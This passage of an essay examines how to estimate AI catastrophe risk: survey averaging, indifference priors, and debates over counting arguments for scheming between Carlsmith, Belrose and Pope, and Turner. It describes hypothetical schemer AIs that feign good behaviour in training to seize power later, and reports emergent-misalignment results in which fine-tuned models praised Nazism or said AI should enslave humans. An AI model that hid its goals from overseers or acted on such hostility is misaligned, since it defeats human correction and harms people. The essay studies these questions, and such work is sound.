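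But using odds doesn't solve the problem when the two possibilities aren't symmetric. The same commenter described a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The average chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which would imply an average loss of about $11. Froolow replied that the preference for geometric means was weak, that either average was only a partial summary, and that the essay's main point was about the whole distribution.

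### Low-risk and high-risk worlds

To defend that main point, Froolow compared AI to a house in a neighbourhood where an electrician named Smith wired some of the houses. The average risk of fire is 10% a year, but a house that Smith wired has a 50% risk and any other house has about 1%. The owner of a safe house can skip expensive insurance, and the owner of a dangerous one should rewire it or sell. An owner who knows only the average can't tell which to do, and so should find out who did the wiring.

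This is a good argument for research into which kind of world we live in. Froolow thinks the most useful question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them, since the answer would tell us more than any of the other five steps about whether the risk is low or high. But until the owner finds out about Smith, her chance of a fire this year is still 10%. The essay's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is consistent with an average risk of nearly 10%, just as an insurer who charges for a 1% risk can lose money on a street where most houses are safe.

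It is also less clear for AI what a "low-risk world" is. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* showed that we can split a 10% risk in many ways:

- an even chance of 9.9% and 10.1%
- an even chance of 1% and 19%
- a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%

The overall risk is the same under the first and third splits, even though the first has no low-risk worlds and almost all of the third's worlds are low-risk. If we split the possibilities finely enough, catastrophe is certain in 10% of worlds and impossible in the rest. The median risk therefore means little until we specify what separates the worlds. Smith's wiring is a fact the owner can discover, but no comparable fact separates the 5,000 simulated worlds, which are combinations of different people's answers.

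Mixing those answers also loses information about how each person's answers are correlated. Suppose one person gives 90% for all six steps and another gives 10% for all six. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of about 53% and 0.0001%, which average about 27%. If a computer instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average for each step is 50% and the average total is 1.6%. The results differ because the first calculation treats each person's six answers as a single view that might be right, while the second treats the six disagreements as unrelated.

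The survey shows a milder version of this. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives an average of about 17%, compared with under 10% for the mixed answers. Froolow admits the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, but doesn't think this invalidates it. Correlation probably matters a lot for AI, because someone who learned that machines easily deceive their makers would have to raise her estimates for several steps at once.

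The result also depends on the assumption that catastrophe requires six things to go wrong. A critic commenting on *Dissolving AI Risk* predicted that the same survey and method would give a much higher risk if the model had many separate routes to catastrophe, and thought that result would be just as misleading. For example, suppose that safety requires six things to go right, and people's answers for each are spread evenly around 50%. The same calculation gives safety an average chance of about 1.6%. Uncertainty makes whichever outcome requires many conditions look unlikely, so the modeller first has to decide whether that outcome is catastrophe or safety.

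Froolow answered that Carlsmith's was the only full numerical model available, and that people who believe in many routes to catastrophe should publish their own models. The request is reasonable, but the lack of a published alternative is weak evidence that Carlsmith's structure is right. Froolow also planned a second essay on doubts about the structure, and agreed that the first should claim less about AI catastrophe in general.

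The 1.6% is also sensitive to a few very low answers. When Froolow removed outliers, including the lowest tenth of the estimates, the figure rose to about 7%, and Froolow called this sensitivity an important limitation. Nearly every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6% when asked directly. A commenter cited a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, in which the lowest answer was 1.9%. Calling 1.6% a community's best guess is odd when almost nobody in it would give a number that low. Froolow expected this reaction and thinks people misjudge chains of probabilities, which they often do. But the ordinary average of the simulated results, which already accounts for uncertainty in the chain, is about six times as high as 1.6%.

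### The comparison with climate change

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute for longer. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014) that uncertainty strengthens the case for concern. They are replying to opponents of emissions cuts, who often say that the science is too uncertain to justify the cost.

Their main premise is that each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the warming. If we were sure of 3 degrees, the damage would be 9 units. If 1.5 and 4.5 degrees were equally likely, the average warming would still be 3 degrees, but the average damage would be 11.25 units (the average of 2.25 and 20.25). The extra damage at 4.5 degrees is greater than the damage avoided at 1.5, so more uncertainty means more expected damage. They add that this holds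 whether the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide or only slightly.

The argument is partly about how bad outcomes would be, so wider uncertainty can raise expected harm even while lowering the probability of catastrophe. In the earlier example, replacing a 10% chance of −4 with a 5% chance each of −6 and −2 halved the probability of catastrophe. If harm grew with the square of the distance below zero, expected harm would still rise by a quarter, because −6 would be more than twice as harmful as −4.

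For AI, the premise applies best to someone who expects moderate harm or none, because the outcome could be much worse than she expects and the damage might grow quickly as it worsens. But the harm has a limit, since even a more hostile AI can't kill anyone else once everyone is dead. If someone already expects extinction, the outcome can't be much worse than she expects, but it could be much better. If we count every catastrophe as equally bad, widening her uncertainty lowers the expected harm, just as it lowered the probability of catastrophe from 97.7% to 84.1% in the first table.

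Climate scientists can estimate the likely range of warming from physics, temperature records and the planet's distant past, so they have reasons for where to put the middle of the probability curve before they argue about its width. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet. But whether more uncertainty should make a person more or less worried depends on where she puts the middle.

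## How an ignorance prior depends on the choice of outcome space

Someone with no good evidence about where to center her probability curve still needs a starting point, and the oldest suggestion is to treat every possibility alike. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace divides a question into equally possible cases and takes the probability of an event to be the share of cases in which it happens. Two throws of a coin have four such cases: heads twice, heads then tails, tails then heads, and tails twice. Three include a head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4.

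A player who tosses a coin at most twice, stopping as soon as she throws a head, would see only three cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails twice. If she treated these as equally possible, she would put the probability of throwing a head at 2/3. She would be wrong, because her first case is twice as likely as either of the others, but we know this only from knowing how coins behave. Laplace called judging how possible each case is "one of the most delicate points" of the theory of chance.

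### The principle of indifference

Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) gave the principle of indifference its usual name. Under this principle, alternatives have equal probabilities if we know of no reason to favour one over another. Keynes then showed how easily this leads to contradictions.

Keynes criticized the economist William Stanley Jevons for giving a probability of 1/2 to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", which is much the same as Alexander's rule for bloxors. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given 1/2 to "A Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube". The mathematician George Boole, whom Keynes quotes, thought complete ignorance should be expressed as 0/0, which could stand for any number. Defenders of imprecise probability would probably sympathize with Boole's view.

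In another of Keynes's examples, someone knows nothing about the size or population of any country. She has no reason to think a stranger more likely to live in Great Britain than in France, or in Ireland than in France. If she therefore treats each pair as equally likely, the stranger is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But she also has no reason to favour the British Isles over France, so by the same reasoning those two should be equally likely. Pointing out that the British Isles have two parts hardly helps, since the number of names on a map isn't evidence about how many people live there.

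The outcomes of AI can also be divided in different ways, and the choice changes the probability of catastrophe even when we have learned nothing new about AI. If we treat catastrophe and no catastrophe as equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is 1/2. Splitting catastrophe into extinction and survival without control, with all three cases equally likely, raises it to 2/3. Then splitting no catastrophe into a golden age, a modest improvement and a world much like today's lowers it to 2/5.

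### Chords and cubes

These examples might suggest that the trouble lies in using names, and that a measurable quantity would be safer. In the late 1880s, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that it isn't. He imagined a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, all three corners touching the circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) chosen at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to work it out:

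- Choose the two ends of the chord at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if its second end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Choose the chord's distance from the centre at random. The chord is longer than a side if it passes within half a radius of the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
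- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls in a smaller circle with half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats all the possibilities alike, but the methods define those possibilities differently. There are many more than three methods. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that indifference requires only that the chances stay the same when we rotate the circle, which is compatible with every answer from 0 to 1.

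The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a simpler example, which Smithson retells with cubes of a different size in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 feet. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 foot is 1/2. Such a cube has faces of at most 1 square foot, and the factory's cubes can have faces of up to 4 square feet, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. It also has a volume of at most 1 cubic foot, out of a possible 8, so if all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

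A person who knows nothing about the length of a cube's side also knows nothing about its volume. But if she treats all lengths as equally likely, she must accept a 50% chance that the volume falls in the bottom eighth of its range, which is quite a strong opinion about the volume.

### The same test on AI

People in the AI dispute have spread their probabilities evenly over very different things:

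| What gets equal weight | Result |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe and no catastrophe | 50% chance of catastrophe |
| A hundred scenarios, one of which is extinction | 1% chance of extinction |
| Every number of survivors from 0 to 8 billion | About a 1 in 8 billion chance of extinction |
| Life and death for each person, independently | About 4 billion deaths and almost no chance of extinction |
| Every molecular configuration of the solar system | Almost certain extinction |

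The first row is Alexander's rule, the second is his reconstruction of Cowen, and the last is the illustration Yudkowsky gave before he switched to goals. Hardly anyone would defend the two middle rows, but they follow from the same principle as the others.

Some outcome spaces are better than others. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Michael Huemer (2009) imagines telling someone that he has a playing card in his pocket. There are 52 cards, so the chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. Someone could also say that the card is a three, a four or something else, and that a four either is or isn't a club. This gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, but nobody finds this calculation as natural as the first.

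We can likewise reject the row about the number of survivors. A war or an engineered disease that could kill nearly everyone affects many people at once, so zero survivors is surely more likely than exactly 3,141,592,653. The row about molecules fails because matter doesn't rearrange itself at random. These are good reasons, but they depend on knowing how wars, diseases and matter behave, so anyone who uses them is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

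The symmetry argument also depends on how we measure outcomes, because "equally spread in both directions" only means something on a particular scale. Suppose we measure outcomes by the number of people alive in 2200, starting from 8 billion. If we widen the range by the same number of people in each direction, extinction is as far from the middle as a doubling of the population. If we widen it by the same factor, a doubling matches a halving, and extinction is infinitely far away. The weaker conclusion, that novelty alone favours neither extreme, still holds because it doesn't specify how the probability divides between them.

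### What maximum entropy adds

Yudkowsky's appeal to maximum entropy sounds more rigorous than indifference, and in one respect it is. The entropy of a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy of a probability distribution is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign changed. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. Higher entropy means more uncertainty about the result.

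Suppose one outcome has probability *a* and another has a smaller probability *b*. Moving a tiny amount of probability from the first to the second raises the entropy by that amount times log(*a*/*b*). The entropy stops rising only when *a* and *b* are equal. So if we know nothing except the list of outcomes, the entropy is highest when they all have the same probability. Maximizing entropy then gives the same result as the principle of indifference, and it depends on the list in the same way.

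Maximum entropy is more useful when we have some further information. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who did much to develop the method, used the example of a die whose average over many throws is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many dice would fit that average. One that shows only 3, 4, 5 and 6, equally often, has an average of 4.5 and an entropy of 2 bits. But it never shows 1 or 2, and we have no reason to rule those out.

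To find the distribution with the highest entropy, we can move probability only in ways that keep the average at 4.5. For example, we can take a little from 4 and give half of it to 3 and half to 5. At the maximum, no such move raises the entropy. Writing p₃, p₄ and p₅ for the probabilities of those faces, this means that p₄ × p₄ must equal p₃ × p₅, and likewise for every three faces in a row. Each face must therefore be more likely than the one before it by the same factor. An average of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.45:

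| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

This has an entropy of about 2.33 bits. It uses the average and assumes nothing else, apart from one thing that is easy to miss. We counted the six faces as equal before we learned the average. That is reasonable for a cube, but other problems may need unequal starting weights. If *m* is the starting weight of each outcome, the quantity to maximize is:

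−Σ p log(p/m)

The weights *m* are the base measure. Moving probability from one outcome to another now raises the total until p/m is the same for both. If there is no further information, p/m must be the same for every outcome. Both sets of numbers add up to 1, so p = m, and the calculation returns the weights that someone put in.

Suppose AI has three possible outcomes: catastrophe, a middling result and a wonderful one. One person gives them equal starting weights and gets a 33% chance of catastrophe. Another starts from the goals an AI might have, decides that nearly all of them end badly, and gets 98% by using starting weights of 98%, 1% and 1%. Both have maximized entropy relative to their starting weights, so both can truthfully say that they added nothing to those weights.

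Evidence can bring the two people's probabilities closer together. If the outcomes score −1, 0 and +1, and both people learned that the average score should be 0, the first would stay at 33% and the second would fall to about 48%. But nobody has evidence about AI that fixes an average the way throws of a die do. Without it, they disagree only about *m*, and maximum entropy gives no way to choose it. Likewise, in the cube example, maximizing the entropy of the length gives 1/2 and maximizing that of the volume gives 1/8.

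Possible goals also can't all be equally likely, because there are infinitely many of them, and infinitely many equal shares can't add up to 100%, however small each share is. So Yudkowsky's later version, in which an AI is equally likely to maximize any computation, can't be literally true, and some computations have to get more weight than others.

### Straws, magnets and shuffled cards

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) thought people had given up on the principle of indifference too quickly. Card players rely on it whenever they calculate the odds of a hand. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell used it to predict how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density. His prediction seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

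Jaynes wanted to apply indifference to whole problems rather than to individual events. If two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, we should give them the same answer. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so if his question has a single answer, that answer must stay the same when we shrink the circle or move it slightly.

Jaynes pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. He showed that if the size of the circle makes no difference, the chance of a long chord must be (1/2)^*q* for some positive number *q*. Choosing two ends at random doesn't meet this condition, because if the method held for one circle it wouldn't hold for a smaller circle inside it. The other two methods do meet it, with *q* equal to 1 for the distance from the centre and 2 for the midpoint. But if moving the circle slightly must also make no difference, *q* can only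 be 1, so the chance is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle until 128 of them had landed across it, and the lengths of the chords fitted his prediction well.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes had assumed his answer without noticing. To work out how moving the circle affects the chords, Jaynes had to picture some way of making them, and he always chose tossed straws. Drory shows that the same requirements about rotation, size and position can produce any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how we picture the chords being made. On this view, the experiment with the broom straws confirmed a description of tossing straws, a method that Bertrand's problem didn't specify.

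Jaynes admitted that his method doesn't always work. Suppose a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if every proportion of wine is equally likely, but 1/3 if every ratio of water to wine is equally likely. Jaynes suspected that the question leaves so much unstated that no answer can stay the same under all the changes it allows.

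For AI, it is hard to find any change that leaves the problem the same. Swapping two cards in a deck before shuffling it doesn't affect anyone's chances, but swapping "make paperclips" with "help the user" does change the problem, because AI companies train their systems to help users and not to make paperclips. Jaynes also said that his prediction about straws strictly holds only for someone with no skill at aiming them. A company that trains an AI is aiming for a particular result, perhaps badly, and the outcome depends on its skill.

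Keynes pointed out that we can apply the principle of indifference only after deciding which facts are irrelevant. We treat black and white balls in an urn as equally likely to be drawn because we have judged that colour makes no difference to the draw. If the black balls were iron, the white ones were tin and we drew them with a magnet, colour would make all the difference. Someone who treats all possible AI goals as equally likely has judged that training is irrelevant, but training seems to favour some goals over others, much as the magnet favours the iron balls.

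### Starting from causes

Huemer proposes a more specific rule. When two ways of dividing up the possibilities conflict, we should give equal probabilities to whichever possibilities explain the others. In his example, somebody draws a marble from a bag whose marbles are red, blue or green, then makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we treat its two positions as equally likely, but 1/3 if we treat the three colours as equally likely. Huemer says that 1/3 is right, because the marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on, and not the reverse.

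Huemer applies the same rule to Sue's 100-mile drive, which took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that it took an hour and a half or less. If all average speeds from 50 to 100 miles an hour are equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed caused the trip's duration. Smithson finds it unclear how the rule would apply to the cubes. If a machine cuts each cube to a certain length, length might determine volume, but if it pours a measured amount of metal into a mould that adjusts to fit, volume might determine length.

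What happens to people depends on what an AI does, which depends partly on its goals. Huemer's rule therefore counts against all five rows of the table above, since they give equal weight to outcomes, and it supports Yudkowsky's decision to start from goals. But an AI's goals also result from earlier causes, including the data its developers used, the behaviour they rewarded and the way the training process turned these into a working system. Counting possible goals while ignoring how the AI got them is the same mistake as counting positions of the lamp.

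Huemer accepts that we often don't know what the most basic level is. Chemists once thought it was atoms, and then physicists found smaller particles. He advises using the most basic level we know of and revising our probabilities when we discover a deeper one. This is sensible, but it means the ignorance prior for AI could change a great deal as people learn more about training.

Smithson objects, more seriously, that even the most basic level can be divided up in different ways. Suppose an unknown process that can produce A or B has produced A 98 times in a row. If we started by treating every sequence of As and Bs as equally likely, the probability of another A is still 50%. If we started by treating every value of the underlying chance of A as equally likely, it is 99%. Huemer prefers the second approach, because the underlying chance explains the results. Keynes, considering black and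 white balls in an urn, preferred the first.

Huemer's 99% depends on the underlying chance staying the same. Smithson considers a rival theory on which the chance stays the same for the first 98 results and is zero after that. Both theories fit the results so far equally well, so if they were equally probable at the start, they still are. The chance of another A is then only about 50%. More results wouldn't help, because we could always write a new rival theory on which the chance drops to zero later.

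The rival theory resembles the worry that an AI will behave well in every test and badly afterwards. It seems silly for a chemical reaction, since nothing special happens after the ninety-eighth result, but the day people start to rely on an AI might be special. We know this because we understand something about tests and about systems that might recognize them, and we could not have learned it from any rule for dividing up possibilities.

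### Giving simpler possibilities more weight

A natural reply to Smithson is that his rival theory is more complicated, because it has to include a date on which everything changes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar reason for trusting ordinary experience. Suppose we have seen 100 of 1,000 ravens, and all were black. If every way of colouring the other 900 black or white is equally likely, the chance that they are all black is less than one in 10^270. To conclude that ravens are generally black, we have to give that hypothesis extra weight from the start, and its simplicity is an attractive reason to do so.

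A standard way to make this precise is to describe each possibility with the shortest computer program that can do so, and to halve the possibility's weight for every extra bit in that program. Possibilities with short programs then get most of the weight, and the total stays finite even if there are infinitely many possible goals.

However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language made for describing physics, "fill space with spirals" might be short, while "leave people alive and in charge" might need a long definition of people. If the second description were 50 bits longer, its outcome would start out about a quadrillion times less likely than the first. In a language whose basic vocabulary came from human writing, the second description might be about as long as the first, or shorter.

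Switching from one general-purpose language to another provably changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a fixed number of bits. With enough evidence, that difference stops mattering, and we can observe as many ravens as we like. But we have no observations of the goals of AI systems that nobody has built, so a difference of 50 bits could account for the whole disagreement about them. To choose a language, we would want to know what is simple for the system that the developers are training, which is another question about training.

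### Do most outcome spaces agree?

The LessWrong discussion of June 2026 that included the billion-dollar bet was about this problem. It began with a post that used Bertrand's chord paradox to criticize counting arguments, which infer that a kind of outcome is likely because more of the possibilities are of that kind. The post's main example resembled Yudkowsky's argument that few goals leave humans alive. It argued that "random" means little until someone specifies the selection process, and compared choosing an outcome space to choosing a map projection, since some world maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

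A critic accepted that there are many possible spaces, but said that friendly goals have a tiny share of almost all of them. A space that gave them a large share would need a lot of very specific information built in. The critic's example was the space of every possible setting of the numbers inside an enormous neural network. Some of these settings would produce a superintelligence, but the critic said only a vanishing fraction of those would produce a friendly one.

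The author replied that the critic's objection was itself a counting argument, because it gave equal weight to each space of goals just as the original argument gave equal weight to each goal. This is correct, but I don't think it fully answers the critic's point.

When several reasonable starting points lead to the same conclusion, that is usually some evidence for it, and statisticians often check their results this way. The similarity of the spaces weakens the critic's case. Random goals, random programs and random networks all describe an AI that nobody has trained, so their agreement is mostly evidence about untrained systems.

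The author's second answer is better. A kind of thing can be extremely rare among the possibilities and still be what a selection process usually produces. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Counting genomes would therefore suggest that intelligent animals almost never have legs. But legs are common among actual animals, because evolution doesn't pick genomes at random.

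The example doesn't show that friendly AI is likely. Evolution often favoured legs because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but training might not similarly favour concern for people. The author admitted that nobody really knows how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill us, and was as sceptical of confident optimists as of confident pessimists.

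Another reader objected that the post's reasoning would rule out using probabilities for anything new. This would be a good objection if every prior were equally arbitrary, but the marble and lamp examples show that some are better than others. The author replied by claiming only that the usual rules for updating probabilities don't determine the initial ones, and that counting possibilities is a poor way to choose them.

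By the end, the two sides were closer than they first seemed. The critic compared a counting argument to noticing that a mole is growing, which is a reason to see a doctor but doesn't prove cancer. The author agreed that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train AI systems. The critic had also illustrated the pessimistic view with made-up numbers, giving a random superintelligent network an astronomically small chance of being friendly, then raising this to about 20% for one that had learned from human data and about 50% after further training. Even on these figures, the first count of possibilities affects the final estimate far less than training does.

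## Whether training leaves an AI's goals to chance

Developers train a neural network by giving it tasks, scoring what it produces, and adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it would score slightly better next time. The standard method for calculating these adjustments is gradient descent. Developers can score only the AI's behaviour, not its goals, so if several goals would lead to the same high-scoring behaviour, the scores alone can't determine which one the AI ends up with.

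### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the most worrying case, an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. He calls such an AI a schemer and assumes that it pursues goals, understands that it is being trained, and cares about what happens after the training session ends.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each session. An AI that wants to collect gold coins in that session will score well. So will one that wants the reward itself, or one that wants gold round things, if coins are the only gold round things it meets. These goals are all fairly specific. A schemer's goal could be almost anything long-term, such as making as many paperclips, staples or happy people as possible for all time, because any such goal would give it a reason to collect coins now, so that the developers leave the goal alone and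 it can act on it later. According to the strict counting argument, there are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring AIs of other kinds, so training will probably produce a schemer unless something favours the others.

The strict argument counts only the AIs that survive selection for high reward, which makes it more careful than counting all possible goals. Counting every possibility ignores the effect of selection. For example, most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but people still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random.

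Carlsmith still doesn't accept the argument, because training may favour one kind of AI over another even when both score well. Similarly, someone whose neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat Mexican food every week because he likes it better. Large ratios may also matter less than they seem to. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals, about 10^30, for every goal of another kind. If each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, a hundred steps would cancel that ratio. He understands from an informal conversation that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

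The version that influences Carlsmith is the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training will avoid schemers. This argument still depends partly on how many goals would lead to scheming. Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to an AI that plays along with training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since very few goals would lead an AI to do that. But he calls the argument unprincipled, and suspects that he may take scheming seriously partly because the people around him do.

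He also gives a reason for hope. Training may favour an AI that simply wants to do the task over a schemer, because a schemer has to spend effort deciding whether to scheme, checking whether it is time to act, and hiding what it is doing.

### The argument that networks should overfit

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that a parallel argument leads to a conclusion known to be false, namely that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits. Such a network gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them, and so fails on new ones. The parallel argument is that a network has to compute something fairly specific to do well on new examples, while an overfitted network can do almost anything on them, so there are "more" networks that overfit.

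Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network trains on 992 of the problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, because each of the other problems could have any of the 19,999 answers. A function picked at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining problems right. The share of functions that get more than half right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. Yet real networks trained on these problems learn to solve new ones.

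Experiments have found that wider networks usually do better on new examples and, with suitable training settings, never do worse. This also contradicts the count, which implies that larger networks should do worse because they can represent more functions, most of them bad.

Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an added reward for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks classified their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many had parameters close to those of an ordinary network that got 98.5% of new cases right. Ordinary training avoids these bad solutions even though they exist very near the good ones.

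Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for both arguments. They add that Huemer's rule of starting from causes doesn't save the argument about scheming, because an AI's goals don't explain its behaviour in the way the rule requires. On their view, an AI learns many habits that apply in different situations, and "goal" is our name for a pattern in them. They compare the worry about hidden goals to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at little black dots. They think the puzzle has no precise answer and that frogs could evolve without one, because they only had to behave well in the situations they were likely to meet.

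This answer works for frogs in ordinary ponds. But if black specks that weren't flies drifted over the pond, it would matter a lot which ones the frog snapped at. People who worry about AI are mainly thinking of situations that training didn't include, especially the first one in which an AI could take power and keep it.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments doesn't justify a figure nearly that low. Refuting an argument only returns the probability to what it was before that argument, and they don't show that this was 0.1%. To support so low a figure, they need evidence that training works against schemers, and they briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to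 change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but thought the possibility that neural networks would overfit deserved real weight before anyone had the evidence. Someone who knew all the philosophical problems with indifference but nothing about neural networks shouldn't have been very surprised to learn that the networks overfit. Reasoning from ignorance often means giving weight to possibilities that turn out to be false.

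Carlsmith returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. We learn that Bob went golfing last week, even though the city has ten cinemas for every golf course. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about Bob's dinner much, because liking golf is different from liking Mexican food.

The golf should still change our estimate somewhat. Picking one of the 1,101 restaurants at random gives a 91% chance of Chinese food. If the golf shows that Bob follows his tastes regardless of how many places there are of each kind, and we don't know his taste in food, we might move towards a third for each cuisine. That is much lower than 91% but still far above 0.1%. The lesson from overfitting is similar, and probably stronger, since it concerns the same training process. It gives us reason to distrust the count, but doesn't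 make the outcome the count favoured very unlikely.

Carlsmith thought it would be more interesting to argue that the success of neural networks may show that training favours a certain kind of solution, and that schemers aren't of that kind. Anyone making this argument has to specify the kind. It can't just be "solutions that work the same way on new data", because a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. If it is "simple solutions", a schemer might qualify, since its goal can be as simple as one likes. But its extra reasoning makes it more complicated, and Carlsmith thinks this matters more. He agreed that direct evidence about what training favours would quickly make the counting argument unimportant.

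He also pointed out that Belrose and Pope had left out two arguments that follow training step by step. In one, an AI early in training picks up a long-term goal that happens to correlate with high reward, and only later realizes that hiding it would be wise. In the other, an AI with a slightly wrong goal comes to understand its training, and the smallest change that would maximize its reward turns it into a schemer. The variety of schemer-like goals makes both arguments more plausible, but neither depends on choosing an AI at random from a list. Carlsmith acknowledges a difficulty with the second argument, which is that gradient descent makes tiny changes that each have to increase reward, and it isn't clear that being slightly more of a schemer does.

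### What there is to count

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, thought that both counting arguments should count settings of a network's parameters rather than functions. Many settings can compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. If training behaves roughly like a random draw, it is closer to a draw from settings than from functions, and some evidence suggests this is a good approximation. A proper argument would therefore have to estimate what share of the high-scoring settings produce schemers. Turner says this is much harder, and that anyone who could do it could probably make basic contributions to the theory of how networks learn.

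Evan Hubinger had already said in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that his counting arguments had always been about parameter settings or about programs weighted by their length. Turner replied that Hubinger agrees nobody understands parameter settings well enough, and that counting programs has even less to do with neural networks than counting functions.

Turner also objects to some of the field's vocabulary, such as "reward." In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number developers use to control how strongly each action changes the network. Turner thinks the word makes people imagine an AI that wants the number, as a dog wants a biscuit, and that some well-known arguments for danger rest on little more than this. Carlsmith's list includes an AI that wants reward, but as one possibility among several.

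Turner doubts that a schemer would emerge from training a model on text and then lightly adjusting it with human feedback. His conclusion excludes systems that people deliberately train to act on their own, and he worries about people who turn models into agents and give them large projects. AI companies have since built many such agents, so the exclusion matters more now than when he wrote.

Readers of Belrose and Pope tried to repair the counting argument by giving simpler goals more weight. One argued that this version correctly predicts that networks will learn addition, because more parameter settings produce simple functions, but still predicts that most of the goals an AI might learn will be wrong. Another asked what the counting then contributes. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess of about 60% will be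 close. When some possibilities are much more probable than others, we learn little by counting them and need to know their probabilities.

Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. So an AI can in practice learn a wrong goal that fits its training data. But when the researchers put the coin in a random place in only a couple of percent of the training levels, the AI learned to fetch it. It didn't learn any of the countless stranger goals that would also have fitted those levels.

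The fix worked because anyone could see the problem by moving the coin. A schemer would fetch the coin wherever the developers put it. Overfitting and scheming differ mainly in whether such a test can detect them, and neither side's parallel removes this difference. An overfitted network fails on new examples, so researchers know that overfitting is rarer than the count implies. A schemer would pass the same check, so the millions of networks that have passed it are only indirect evidence about schemers. The exchange leaves the strict counting argument with very little support, but nobody in it shows which goals training favours when several would produce the same behaviour.

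### Models that learned more than insecure code

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from an accidental discovery that Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and described more fully in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment mentioned the flaw. As expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes gave harmful advice, praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans in reply to ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways like these, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1,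 a newer model, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the code as well as to the code itself. Models they trained to stop refusing harmful requests became more obliging but not broadly hostile. The insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests, even though they volunteered harmful ideas of their own.

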